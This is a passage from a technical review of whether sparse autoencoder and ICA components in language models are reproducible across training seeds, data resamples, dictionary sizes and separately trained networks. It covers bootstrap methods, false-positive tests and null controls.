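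Stable and unstable components also received different labels. Among components whose labels predicted their activity well, 39 per cent of the unstable ones had labels containing the word "substring", compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the unstable labels and 32 per cent of the stable ones. Typical unstable components responded to words beginning with "Tor" or "wr", while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given 100 examples marked as stable or unstable, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new components from their labels alone.

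These group differences don't justify discarding every component that responds to a string of letters. A tenth of the stable components also had labels describing strings of letters, and GPT-2 has to recognise parts of words to complete them. About a thousand unstable components passed the quality filter for labels, so a good label is poor evidence that a component will reappear in another training run.

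### Whether unstable components share a subspace

Two runs can disagree about every direction and still find the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues think that this explains much of the instability. They measured how many dimensions a group of writing vectors occupies by its effective rank,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

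where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix whose columns are the vectors. If $r$ of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. In groups of the same size, the unstable components had an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 per cent for the stable ones. The leading directions of the unstable group in one run also accounted for the unstable groups of other runs almost as well as for their own. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable components from their writing vectors in one run worked nearly as well on another.

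So unstable components tend to occur in the same region of activation space, but that region is large. An effective rank of 65 per cent means about 500 dimensions, and a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture, on average, 65 per cent of the squared length of any set of vectors. The agreement is therefore most informative for the few leading directions, because a random subspace with so few dimensions would capture very little.

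Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial activations whose true components they knew. They created 100 writing vectors in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane, and built each activation by adding 8 of them. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 general vectors almost every time. The components for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar between runs than expected by chance.

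This shows that a crowded plane can make components unstable, but arbitrary axes within the plane can't fully explain the low figure. With a threshold of 0.7, a direction in the plane matches any other within 45.6 degrees on either side, which covers 25 per cent of the circle. If another run had 20 components pointing in random directions in the plane, at least one would match 99.7 per cent of the time. A probability of 0.25 would fit a run with only one component there. Either the SAEs used very few components for the plane, or many of those components pointed partly out of it. Arbitrary axes would almost never match in the 500-dimensional region of GPT-2, which fits the observed instability. The explanation therefore works best when the shared subspace is large, but that is also when sharing a subspace is least informative.

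Shared subspaces also raise doubt about the components that do match, because in a region with many components, one from another run might pass the threshold simply by being nearby. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with SAEs of 8,192 components on Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of Pythia-160M. They compared components' scores on the same tokens and found a median correlation of 0.90 between matched components, and at most 0.03 for the second-best match in the other run. The agreement was even better in crowded regions, so these matches were true counterparts. The test did not cover unstable components, which have no match to compare.

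Lim and colleagues found that crowded components tended to be more stable. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. A component's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary ranked a random stable component above a random unstable one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency. A predictor combining six such statistics from a single run did so 87 per cent of the time. A user with only one SAE could therefore estimate which components would return, although someone must first train several SAEs to fit the predictor. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it ranked 77 per cent of pairs correctly after the researchers rescaled the statistics, but did worse than guessing without rescaling.

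### Type of SAE and length of training

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 components:

| Type | Active components per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
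| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

A ReLU SAE sets negative scores to zero and relies on a penalty to keep most scores there. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each component, and HierarchicalTopK is trained to reconstruct activations well at several levels of sparsity. The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs worst, which suggests a trade-off, though not a fixed one. In the last row, JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK does with 80 active components and has a third as many unstable components, but it uses more active components per token.

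Paulo and Belrose likewise found more agreement with a sparsity penalty than with TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note this conflict and mention a suggested explanation, that the studies had different numbers of dead components. This is plausible because a component that never becomes active stays close to its random starting direction, so it wouldn't be expected to match anything in another run. The ordinary SAEs of Song and colleagues had many components that were rarely active, which lowered their average agreement. The ReLU SAE in the table can't have had many dead components, because so few of its components were unstable. Comparisons between types should therefore report agreement among the active components as well as among all of them.

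The number of components active per token can affect stability more than the type of SAE does. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, 64 per cent of components matched in both other runs when 64 were active per token, 56 per cent when 128 were active, and only 3 per cent when 256 were active. More than two thirds of the components had died at 256, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

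Gerasimov and colleagues varied the length of training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As training got longer, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 per cent, while the stable share was still rising slowly at the end. A shortage of examples probably does not explain the plateau, because a component active on 0.18 per cent of tokens would have had 18 million examples in the longest run. More training of the same kind would probably leave most of this instability in place.

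SAEs with very small dictionaries can agree well between runs. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 components to sort the sentences that a reasoning model writes while solving problems. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained the SAE with five seeds. On average, 93.3 per cent of the components (14 out of 15) matched between two runs, with a mean cosine of 0.89. They contrast this with the 30 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found and conclude that the categories come mainly from the activations. However, the two studies differ in almost every respect, including the model, the unit of text and the size of the dictionary. Fifteen components can describe only the broadest differences between sentences, and runs that agree on those may still disagree on finer ones.

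### Archetypal SAEs and the shared start

In ordinary SAE training, a writing vector can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make runs agree by removing some of this freedom. They worked with image models, where TopK SAEs with different seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.5 after matching. In an archetypal SAE, every writing vector is a weighted average of points from the data:

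$$D = WC, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij} = 1.$$

The rows of $D$ are the writing vectors. In the practical version, the rows of $C$ are cluster centres, which the k-means algorithm finds by grouping similar activations and averaging each group. Training changes the weights $W$ and leaves $C$ fixed. A relaxed version lets each writing vector move a limited distance from its weighted average of the centres. Fel and colleagues report that this made the dictionaries about as stable as those of older methods, without reducing reconstruction quality.

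Brzozowski and Chung object that the runs had identical writing vectors before training began. The reference program starts with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, so $D = C$, and k-means returned the same centres for every run. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison did not have this advantage.

To separate the effects of the constraint and the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with and without each. They measured distance as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of matched writing vectors, so lower values mean more agreement. They also reported the share of variance that the SAE explained.

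| Training | Distance, image model | Explained, image model | Distance, Pythia-160M | Explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres is more consistent between runs than the archetypal SAE, and it reconstructs its input better. Switching off the archetypal constraint in the original program gave exactly the same figures as the last row, because that leaves an ordinary SAE that starts from the same point in every run.

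Another experiment started archetypal SAEs from random weights. On Pythia-160M, the distance between two runs, this time measured from each vector to its nearest counterpart, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal constraint seems to have slowed convergence. Brzozowski and Chung use "stabilisation" for runs moving closer together during training, to distinguish it from agreement at the end, which a shared start can produce on its own.

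Brzozowski and Chung also criticise the use of cosine similarity on uncentred data. If the mean activation $m$ has length 3, and $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 that are perpendicular to each other and to $m$, then the writing vectors $m+a$ and $m+b$ have a cosine of $9/10$, even though they differ from the mean in unrelated directions. The effect was smaller in the real data. The average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36 on Pythia-160M and 0.30 on the image model, and it fell to almost zero after centring. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

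The shared start is the stronger objection, since the results in the table come from centred data. But the experiments were small. They covered one layer of one language model and images of rabbits, and used only the default settings. They show that a shared start can produce the reported kind of gain without the constraint, but the constraint could still help in other settings. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

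The fixed start in archetypal SAEs can be defended as a legitimate part of the method, because it gives everyone who uses the same data nearly the same dictionary, which makes results easier to share. But the runs already agree before training, so their agreement afterward can't show that the activations led them to the same components.

### Other ways to raise agreement

A simpler method is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, a small penalty on squared weights raised the share of live components common to three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent on Pythia-70M. But most components died. With 40 active per token, the number of live components fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared components may therefore have only roughly doubled, from about 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 per cent of 1,699).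 The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not check this by training a small SAE without the penalty.

The percentage of stable components under one training recipe is a poor guide to the percentage under another. In the unpenalised baseline SAEs, fewer than 10 per cent of components had a writing vector that matched at 0.7. Lim and colleagues found 64 per cent for the same layer of the same model, using a dictionary half the size. The number of active components can't explain the gap, because the unpenalised SAEs stayed below 10 per cent at every setting from 40 to 320 active components per token. Training length can also matter a great deal. Of the components that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens and 76 per cent after a billion.

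Gerasimov and colleagues raised agreement without changing how they trained each SAE. They pooled the writing vectors from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest probability of reappearing, and tuned the resulting SAE on another 2 million tokens. This SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and performed similarly on standard tests. A dictionary built from the least reproducible vectors reconstructed activations less well than an SAE trained for the same short time from a random start.

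During tuning, some components of the pooled dictionary moved towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues think this suggests that such directions help with reconstruction. The movement also shows that selecting reproducible components doesn't ensure they stay reproducible once training resumes. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the reappearance probabilities by comparing the pooled dictionary with ordinary runs, not with a second pool built from new runs.

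Other methods order or group the components. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe them, ordered SAEs must reconstruct the activation from the first few components alone, then from a longer list, and so on. This removes some freedom to rotate directions within a plane, because one direction usually reconstructs the activation better on its own than the others do. HierarchicalTopK uses a related idea and had fewer unstable components than TopK, but its reconstructions were somewhat worse. Another method assigns components to groups and adjusts the encoder so that each group is active with a chosen frequency.

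Changing what counts as an error also has an effect. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the squared length of the error $e = \hat{x}-x$ with

$$e^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}e,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the usual squared error, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, errors in directions of low variance count for more. Larger values of $\alpha$ could make components more reproducible, but explained variance fell substantially.

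Mutual Feature Regularization, which *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* mentions among earlier work, trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar components. This may well produce better SAEs, but agreement between those runs is no longer evidence about the activations, because the training objective rewards it.

### "It returns in every run, so it is real"

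Finding a component in all 96 runs would show that the network has that component only if three assumptions hold: the activations are the only thing the runs shared that could have produced the agreement, a result determined by the activations reflects their structure rather than a bias in the method, and that structure is a unit the network represents or uses.

How much the agreement is worth depends on a ratio:

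$$\frac{P(\text{the component returns} \mid \text{it is real})}{P(\text{the component returns} \mid \text{it is not real})}.$$

If both probabilities are close to 1, a return tells us almost nothing, however many runs there are.

Meaningless directions are more likely to return when two runs start with the same writing vectors, and they will return if training moves those vectors only a little. Researchers can give runs the same start unintentionally. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose suspect that earlier successes in matching components across neighbouring layers of those models depended on the shared seed.

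Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each used one data order for all their seeds, and Brzozowski and Chung found the same in the code of Song and colleagues. Lim and colleagues think this probably made their runs easier to match. Random choices other than the starting point also affect the result. On Pythia-160M, ordinary SAEs that began with identical writing vectors still ended 0.112 apart, compared with 0.200 for those with random starts. A component that returned in all 96 runs on GPT-2 therefore did so despite different starting points, but nobody has tested whether it would return with a different data order.

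PCA is a counterexample to the assumption about structure. It would return the same blend of two sources on every run. If the variances differ, it would also return the same directions every time for Gaussian data with no separate sources. Both probabilities in the ratio are therefore 1, and even a thousand repetitions would add no evidence. TopK SAEs are a less extreme case because their results vary with the starting point. But all 96 runs had the same requirement to rebuild activations from 64 components, and a direction could recur every time because it suits that requirement. A component that also appeared in a method with different constraints, such as ICA, would be harder to dismiss as a product of the method. The SAE percentages can't be assumed to hold for ICA, because Liu and Han didn't compare ICA runs with different seeds.

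Structure that is clearly in the activations may still not be a unit of the network. It may come from an accident in the text, like the repeated software licence that produced a false "legal language" component, or no later layer may use it. The masking test gives some evidence that GPT-2 uses the stable components, since removing them damaged its predictions more than removing less stable ones. But the test removed components in groups, so it can't establish the role of any single one.

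Agreement across independent starts shows that the component doesn't depend on one particular starting point. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a direction that training left arbitrary would almost never match at 0.7 in 95 other runs. The agreement therefore shows that TopK SAEs with these settings, trained on these activations in this order, find nearly the same direction from almost any start. Other researchers can rely on finding the component again and can compare their results for it. Training does not reliably find a component that returned in only three of the 95 runs, even if its label is excellent.

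## Whether components survive new data and a different number of components

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. Agreement among these SAEs is evidence of algorithmic reliability, which means a procedure gives the same answer when repeated on the same data. Statistical reliability means it also gives the same answer on another sample from the same source.

PCA shows how far apart the two can be. It has no random start, so its algorithmic reliability is perfect. But suppose that the two widest directions in some Gaussian data have variances of $\lambda_1 = 1.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.00$. In a sample of $n$ independent activations, the angle of the first direction has a standard error of about

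$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/n}}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

radians. For 10,000 activations this is 58 degrees, so another sample could put the direction almost anywhere in the plane. For a million it is 5.8 degrees.

### Resampling documents

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples when only one sample is available. For a collection of $N$ documents it works like this:

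1. Draw $N$ documents at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole fit on the activations from these documents, including the mean, the whitening and any rule for choosing the number of components.
3. Find the best match for each original component, using the correlation of scores on a common set of tokens.
4. Do this many times and look at the spread of the correlations for each component.

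Resampling single tokens would be easier than resampling documents, but it makes components look more reliable than they are because tokens from the same document resemble each other. Liu and Han's sample has a million tokens from 10,000 documents, or about 100 per document. If one odd document is responsible for a component, each resample of tokens still includes about 63 of that document's 100 tokens, many of them more than once, so the component keeps reappearing. Resampling whole documents leaves that document out of 37 per cent of the resamples, and the component doesn't appear in those.

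Token resampling also understates ordinary sampling error. If a quantity has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens of the same document, using 100 tokens per document multiplies the variance of its average by $1 + 99\times0.05 = 5.95$. The million tokens then give the same precision as about 168,000 independent ones, and standard errors from a token bootstrap are too small by a factor of 2.4.

Resampling documents can also fail to expose a false component that comes from duplicated text. A document that occurs in three copies is missing from only 5 per cent of resamples, and one that occurs in dozens is almost never missing. Resampling would therefore not have exposed the false "legal language" component, which came from a repeated software licence. Detecting such cases requires removing duplicates first or resampling larger units, such as whole websites.

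### Bootstrapping brain recordings

Researchers who apply ICA to brain recordings have the same difficulty, because neighbouring time points are alike. In *RELICA*, Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues (2014) resampled scalp recordings from 14 people doing a memory task. They drew 1.4-second stretches around each letter the person saw, which correspond to documents. For each person, they ran ICA on 150 resamples, each with a new random start, and grouped the resulting components into 71 clusters, as many as there were recording channels. They scored the clusters with ICASSO's quality index.

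They added a second measure that does not depend on repetition. Activity in a small patch of the brain produces a characteristic pattern of voltages on the scalp, so they measured how well each component's pattern fitted a single patch. On average, 15 of a person's 71 clusters passed both thresholds. Interference from the 60-hertz power supply had a quality index above 96 per cent but failed the second test. Interpretability researchers have no equally simple measure of whether a component is plausible. The closest substitute is probably to intervene on the component to test whether later layers use it.

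RELICA changes the sample and the random start together, so a low index could come from either. Running ICA with several starts on the original sample would show how much variation remains when the data stay fixed. The choice of algorithm clearly mattered too. On the same recordings, the median index was 90 per cent with InfoMax and 81 per cent with FastICA, and about a fifth of the FastICA fits failed to converge. Artoni and colleagues also discarded any fit that put two components into one cluster, because they suspected it had not converged. This is sensible, but it makes the remaining components look somewhat more reliable than they would to someone who ran ICA once.

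For SAEs, 150 training runs may take too much compute. Artoni and colleagues mention an earlier method that needs less, which splits the data in half and fits each half separately. With text, the split should again be between documents, so that a component that rests on one document can appear in only one half. Each fit has only half the data, so a weakly determined component may fail this check even if the full sample would have been enough.

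### A false-positive rate for a match

A bootstrap shows how similar matched components are, but not how similar they would be by chance. Hyvärinen's *ISCTEST* provides a program that tests this. The user runs ICA separately on several people, on several sessions with one person, or on two parts of one data set. The program then looks for groups of components that resemble each other more than would be expected by chance, at an error rate the user sets. Each group has at most one component from each data set.

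The null hypothesis is that each fit returns random perpendicular directions in whitened space, unrelated to those of the other fits. ICA would do this on Gaussian data. Under this hypothesis, the correlation between two components from different fits has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, as for any two random directions in $d$ dimensions.

Comparing every component in one 768-component fit with every component in another gives 589,824 pairs. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5 per cent, a simple correction limits the chance for each pair to about one in 12 million. An absolute correlation of only 0.19 meets this standard. The scores of two such components share less than 4 per cent of their variance, which is too little to call them the same component. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the fits have something in common, but the size of the correlation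 is needed to judge how similar they are.

Hyvärinen's program can compare either writing vectors or scores, and the choice depends on what the data sets share. In language models there are two natural counterparts to a "subject":

| "Subjects" | What they share | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| One network on separate collections of text | The activation space | Writing vectors |
| Separately trained networks on the same text | The tokens | Scores |

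Comparing fits to different collections of text tests whether a component depends on the choice of text, while comparing different networks tests whether training tends to produce it. A component that appears in only one network may still be a reliable finding about that network. Similarly, the absence of a Python indentation component from a fit to novels would not count against it. Hyvärinen warns against using components pooled by ICASSO as input to the program, presumably because the null hypothesis requires components to be perpendicular in whitened space, and pooled components need not be.

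### The training text

The training text can also affect how well SAEs trained with different seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because researchers train them on text that the language model handles poorly. They had each language model generate text for training its SAEs, starting from only the start-of-text marker. For comparison, they used instruction-and-answer datasets, which the Pythia models had not been tuned on. For each dataset, they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and counted the components that matched at a threshold of 0.7 under the best one-to-one pairing.

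| Training text | Shared components, Pythia 1.4B | Shared components, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The results for the larger model fit the hypothesis, but on the smaller model only FLAN stands out. Agreement was also lower with text from the other Pythia model than with a model's own text, at 22.9 per cent instead of 29.1 on the larger model and 68.9 instead of 71.5 on the smaller.

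The advantage disappeared against ordinary web text. On five other models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs trained on the model's own text agreed less across seeds than SAEs trained on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Cho and colleagues think that web text is varied enough to cover what these models learned, and that the text they generated from the models was too narrow, particularly in its openings. Both explanations are possible, but each figure comes from one pair of seeds, so small differences may be noise. Most of the SAEs were also trained on only 100 million tokens, so some of the disagreement could come from unfinished training.

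These experiments always compare two SAEs trained on the same collection. They show that components are more repeatable on some collections than on others, but not whether a component learned from one collection would also be learned from another. Testing this would require matching SAEs trained on different collections and comparing their agreement with the agreement between seeds within each collection.

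### Separately trained networks

Cosine similarity between component directions from different networks may be meaningless. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so two training runs need not use the same coordinates.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. He took an SAE trained on one copy and applied it to the activations of the others. The explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer, and a negative value means that the SAE did worse than always predicting the mean. He then looked for the rotation that best aligns the two networks. If the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the centred activations of the two networks on the same tokens, this is

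$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\|A_2O - A_1\|_F,$$

and the solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_2^\top A_1$. After this rotation the same SAE explained between 85 and 99 per cent of the variance.

McCann concludes that SAE components are universal up to a rotation, but his other results support a weaker conclusion. After rotation, the average correlation between individual components' scores on the two networks was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. By comparison, Lim and colleagues found a median of 0.90 for matched components of two SAEs on a single copy of a model this size. On a much smaller network, McCann's SAEs also explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. An SAE can thus reconstruct data well without any of its components detecting their usual patterns,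 so the recovery after rotation may show little more than that the rotation aligned the covariances.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with his explanation. He reports that the rotations look completely random, yet SAEs trained separately on different copies have writing vectors that match with an average cosine similarity of about 0.92. A random rotation would turn the writing vectors along with the activations, so with about 4,000 components in 512 dimensions, the best match should be near 0.2. One possible cause is that all the SAEs started from the same random vectors and changed little in training, since he used only about 65,000 tokens to train and evaluate them. If so, the high similarities come from the shared starting vectors rather than from the networks.

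The study is a preprint by one researcher on small models, but the practical advice doesn't depend on its strongest claims. Anyone comparing directions between networks should either align the activations first and test the alignment on text not used to fit it, or compare scores on the same tokens. This also applies to checkpoints from the same training run. An SAE trained on an early checkpoint of Pythia-70M had an explained variance of −0.86 on the final checkpoint, and 0.73 after rotation.

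### The number of components in ICA

Even with one network and one sample, the answer changes with the number of components. Suppose that two independent sources with unit variance write along $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. The activation is then

$$\bigl(s_1+s_2,\; 0.1\,(s_1-s_2)\bigr).$$

ICA recovers both sources when it is set to find two components, but if it is set to find one, a standard program first keeps only the direction of greatest variance. That direction is the first coordinate, which has 99 per cent of the total variance. The single component the program returns is the sum of the two sources. Raising the number of components from one to two therefore splits this mixture into its separate sources.

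If there are more components than sources, the extra components that ICA returns contain only noise, as *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) points out. These will usually change from run to run, so the share of reproducible components can fall even if no useful components have been lost.

ICA Lens halves the number of components in a layer until the fit meets its stopping rule. With a million normalised activations, two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers did not meet the rule with all 768 components, so their fits have at most 384. Liu and Han then compare layers by the excess kurtosis of their components. A layer with fewer components may have lower values because merging sources lowers the kurtosis. It may also have lost rare, heavy-tailed directions with little variance, which would lower the typical value, or nearly Gaussian ones, which would raise it.

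Their measure of context depends more directly on the number of components. To find out how much preceding text a component needs, they cut each of its strongest examples down to the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They record the shortest piece on which the component is again among the 15 with the largest absolute scores and has its original sign. This test is easier to pass when there are fewer components. If the ranking and the sign were random, a component would pass at a given length 1 per cent of the time with 768 components, 2 per cent with 384 and 31 per cent with 24. Layers that were hard to fit have fewer components, so they will tend to look less dependent on context than they are.

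A fairer comparison would fit every layer with the smallest number of components that any layer needed, and use a fixed percentage instead of the top 15. Fitting half as many components to the layers that converged at full width would also show how much halving alone changes the results.

### Larger dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE dictionary contains a canonical set of components, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 components.

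Their first method, stitching, moves components from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a component lowers the reconstruction error, it captures something the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, and the new component should replace its counterpart instead of being added alongside it. Testing every combination would take too long, but a component's highest cosine similarity with the smaller SAE's writing vectors predicted fairly well whether adding it would help. Components below 0.7 tended to lower the error, and those above 0.7 tended to raise it.

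Of the 1,536 components in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no match in the smallest at a cosine similarity of 0.7. Adding these 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest SAE was incomplete, because random starts can't explain so many new components when 94 per cent of components matched between SAEs of the same size.

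Some of the matched components resembled several components of the smaller SAE at once, rather than a narrower version of a single one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six components, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine components, one for each combination, and use only one of them. A penalty on the sum of the scores also favours the combination. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular writing vectors of length 1 and each has a score of 1, the sum is 2, while a single "blue square" vector of length 1 needs a score of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Training can therefore favour combinations even when colour and shape are independent.

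To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the writing vectors of the SAE with 49,152 components. The meta-SAE had 2,304 components and used about four to rebuild each vector. A component for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. The meta-SAE's writing vectors were similar to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 components. To test the labels, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a component's parts and asked it to pick the component from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

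This is good evidence that many components in large SAEs share parts, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the writing vectors, and the other 45 per cent could include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. The label test can't rule this out, because "scientist" and "German" would be enough to pick Einstein out from four random alternatives.

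Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single components to classify texts, accuracy did not rise steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between data sets.

### Unreliable or merely coarse

If a component for banks splits into two narrower ones when researchers double the number of components, one can call the original unreliable because it depended on how many components they chose.

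One can also call the old component coarse. The two new components together carry the same information in more detail. A researcher who was using the old component to find the word "bank" has no reason to stop using it.

To check whether a component was coarse and has split into finer ones, one can predict its old score from the new scores, on text that neither fit used, and count how many new components the prediction needs. If two or three explain nearly all of the old score's variance, the component was coarse. If the prediction needs dozens, the old direction has no simple counterpart in the new fit, and "coarse" is the wrong description. The count matters because a full-width ICA fit can reproduce any linear score exactly if it may use all its components. This test is better than setting a threshold on the correlation between the old score and each new one. If the old score is the sum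 of two independent scores with equal variance, its correlation with each is 0.71. If it is the sum of three, the correlation is 0.58. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore count a split into two as a survival and a split into three as a disappearance, although both preserve the same information.

A component can split cleanly in a larger dictionary even when the new components are no truer than the old one. If "blue" is replaced by "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", the three new scores will predict the old one very well, but the smaller dictionary described colours and shapes more simply.

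## What the same procedure finds where there is nothing to find

A null control shows what the same procedure returns from data without the structure in question, provided that the researcher uses the same settings and the same measure for the real data and the control. Repeated fits, new documents and larger dictionaries only show how much a component depends on the researcher's choices.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's example is a BERT model with random weights. Some principal components of its activations on 300 film-review sentences correlated with whether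 the sentence was positive, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. About one test in twenty passes that threshold by chance, and a standard correction for the number of tests removes such results. It doesn't remove effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a randomised network, so these are harder to deal with.

### Choosing a control

A control removes some structure and keeps the rest, so the choice depends on the claim.

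| Control | What it keeps | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in the real activations | The activations | The component differs from a typical direction |
| New fit to Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | Sample size, variances, correlations | The activations contain non-Gaussian structure that the method can find |
| New fit after shuffling each coordinate separately across tokens | The distribution of each coordinate | The component depends on how the coordinates vary together |
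| New fit to an untrained network on the same text | The text and the architecture | Training produced the component |

The shuffled control can mislead users of ICA because the shuffled data still have structure that ICA can find. Shuffling each of the 768 coordinates separately makes them independent, so the shuffled data fit the ICA model perfectly, with the coordinate axes as writing vectors. If at most one coordinate is Gaussian, ICA can recover these axes, and they should return in every run. Some of the components may also have high kurtosis, because a few coordinates of a language model's activations tend to take extreme values.

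Shuffling whole activations among the tokens leaves the ICA solution unchanged, because ICA ignores the order of the activations. But the shuffle breaks the link between the activations and the text, so it can serve as a control for the labels people give to components. Anyone who still finds a convincing pattern in a component's top-activating tokens after the shuffle is finding it in randomly selected text.

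*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists a random rotation of the activations as a control. This is uninformative for ICA because the components rotate with the data and keep the same scores. It is useful for testing claims about single coordinates, since a rotation should destroy any effect that depends on them.

### The kurtosis comparison in ICA Lens

As a control, Liu and Han drew 32,768 random directions for each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and computed the excess kurtosis of the scores over a million tokens. They computed the same measure for the writing vectors of public SAEs and the reading vectors of their ICA components. In all three models, the scores for random directions were close to Gaussian, the SAE directions had higher kurtosis, and the ICA directions had the highest.

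SAE training doesn't optimize for high kurtosis, so the SAE result suggests that directions useful for sparse reconstruction also tend to be non-Gaussian. But the comparison with ICA is uneven because it uses writing vectors for SAEs and reading vectors for ICA. An SAE's actual scores are zero on most tokens and can have much higher kurtosis than projections onto its writing vectors. For example, a component with the same positive score on 0.44 per cent of tokens, and zero elsewhere, has an excess kurtosis of about 220.

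ICA's advantage over random directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because ICA chose its directions to be as non-Gaussian as possible. A search for extreme directions will beat directions that nobody searched for, even in pure noise. A fair control therefore has to include the search:

1. Set aside half of the documents.
2. Fit ICA to activations from the other half, and compute each component's excess kurtosis on both halves.
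3. Draw the same number of rows from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the fitted activations. Run the same fit on them, including the stopping rule and any reduction in the number of components.
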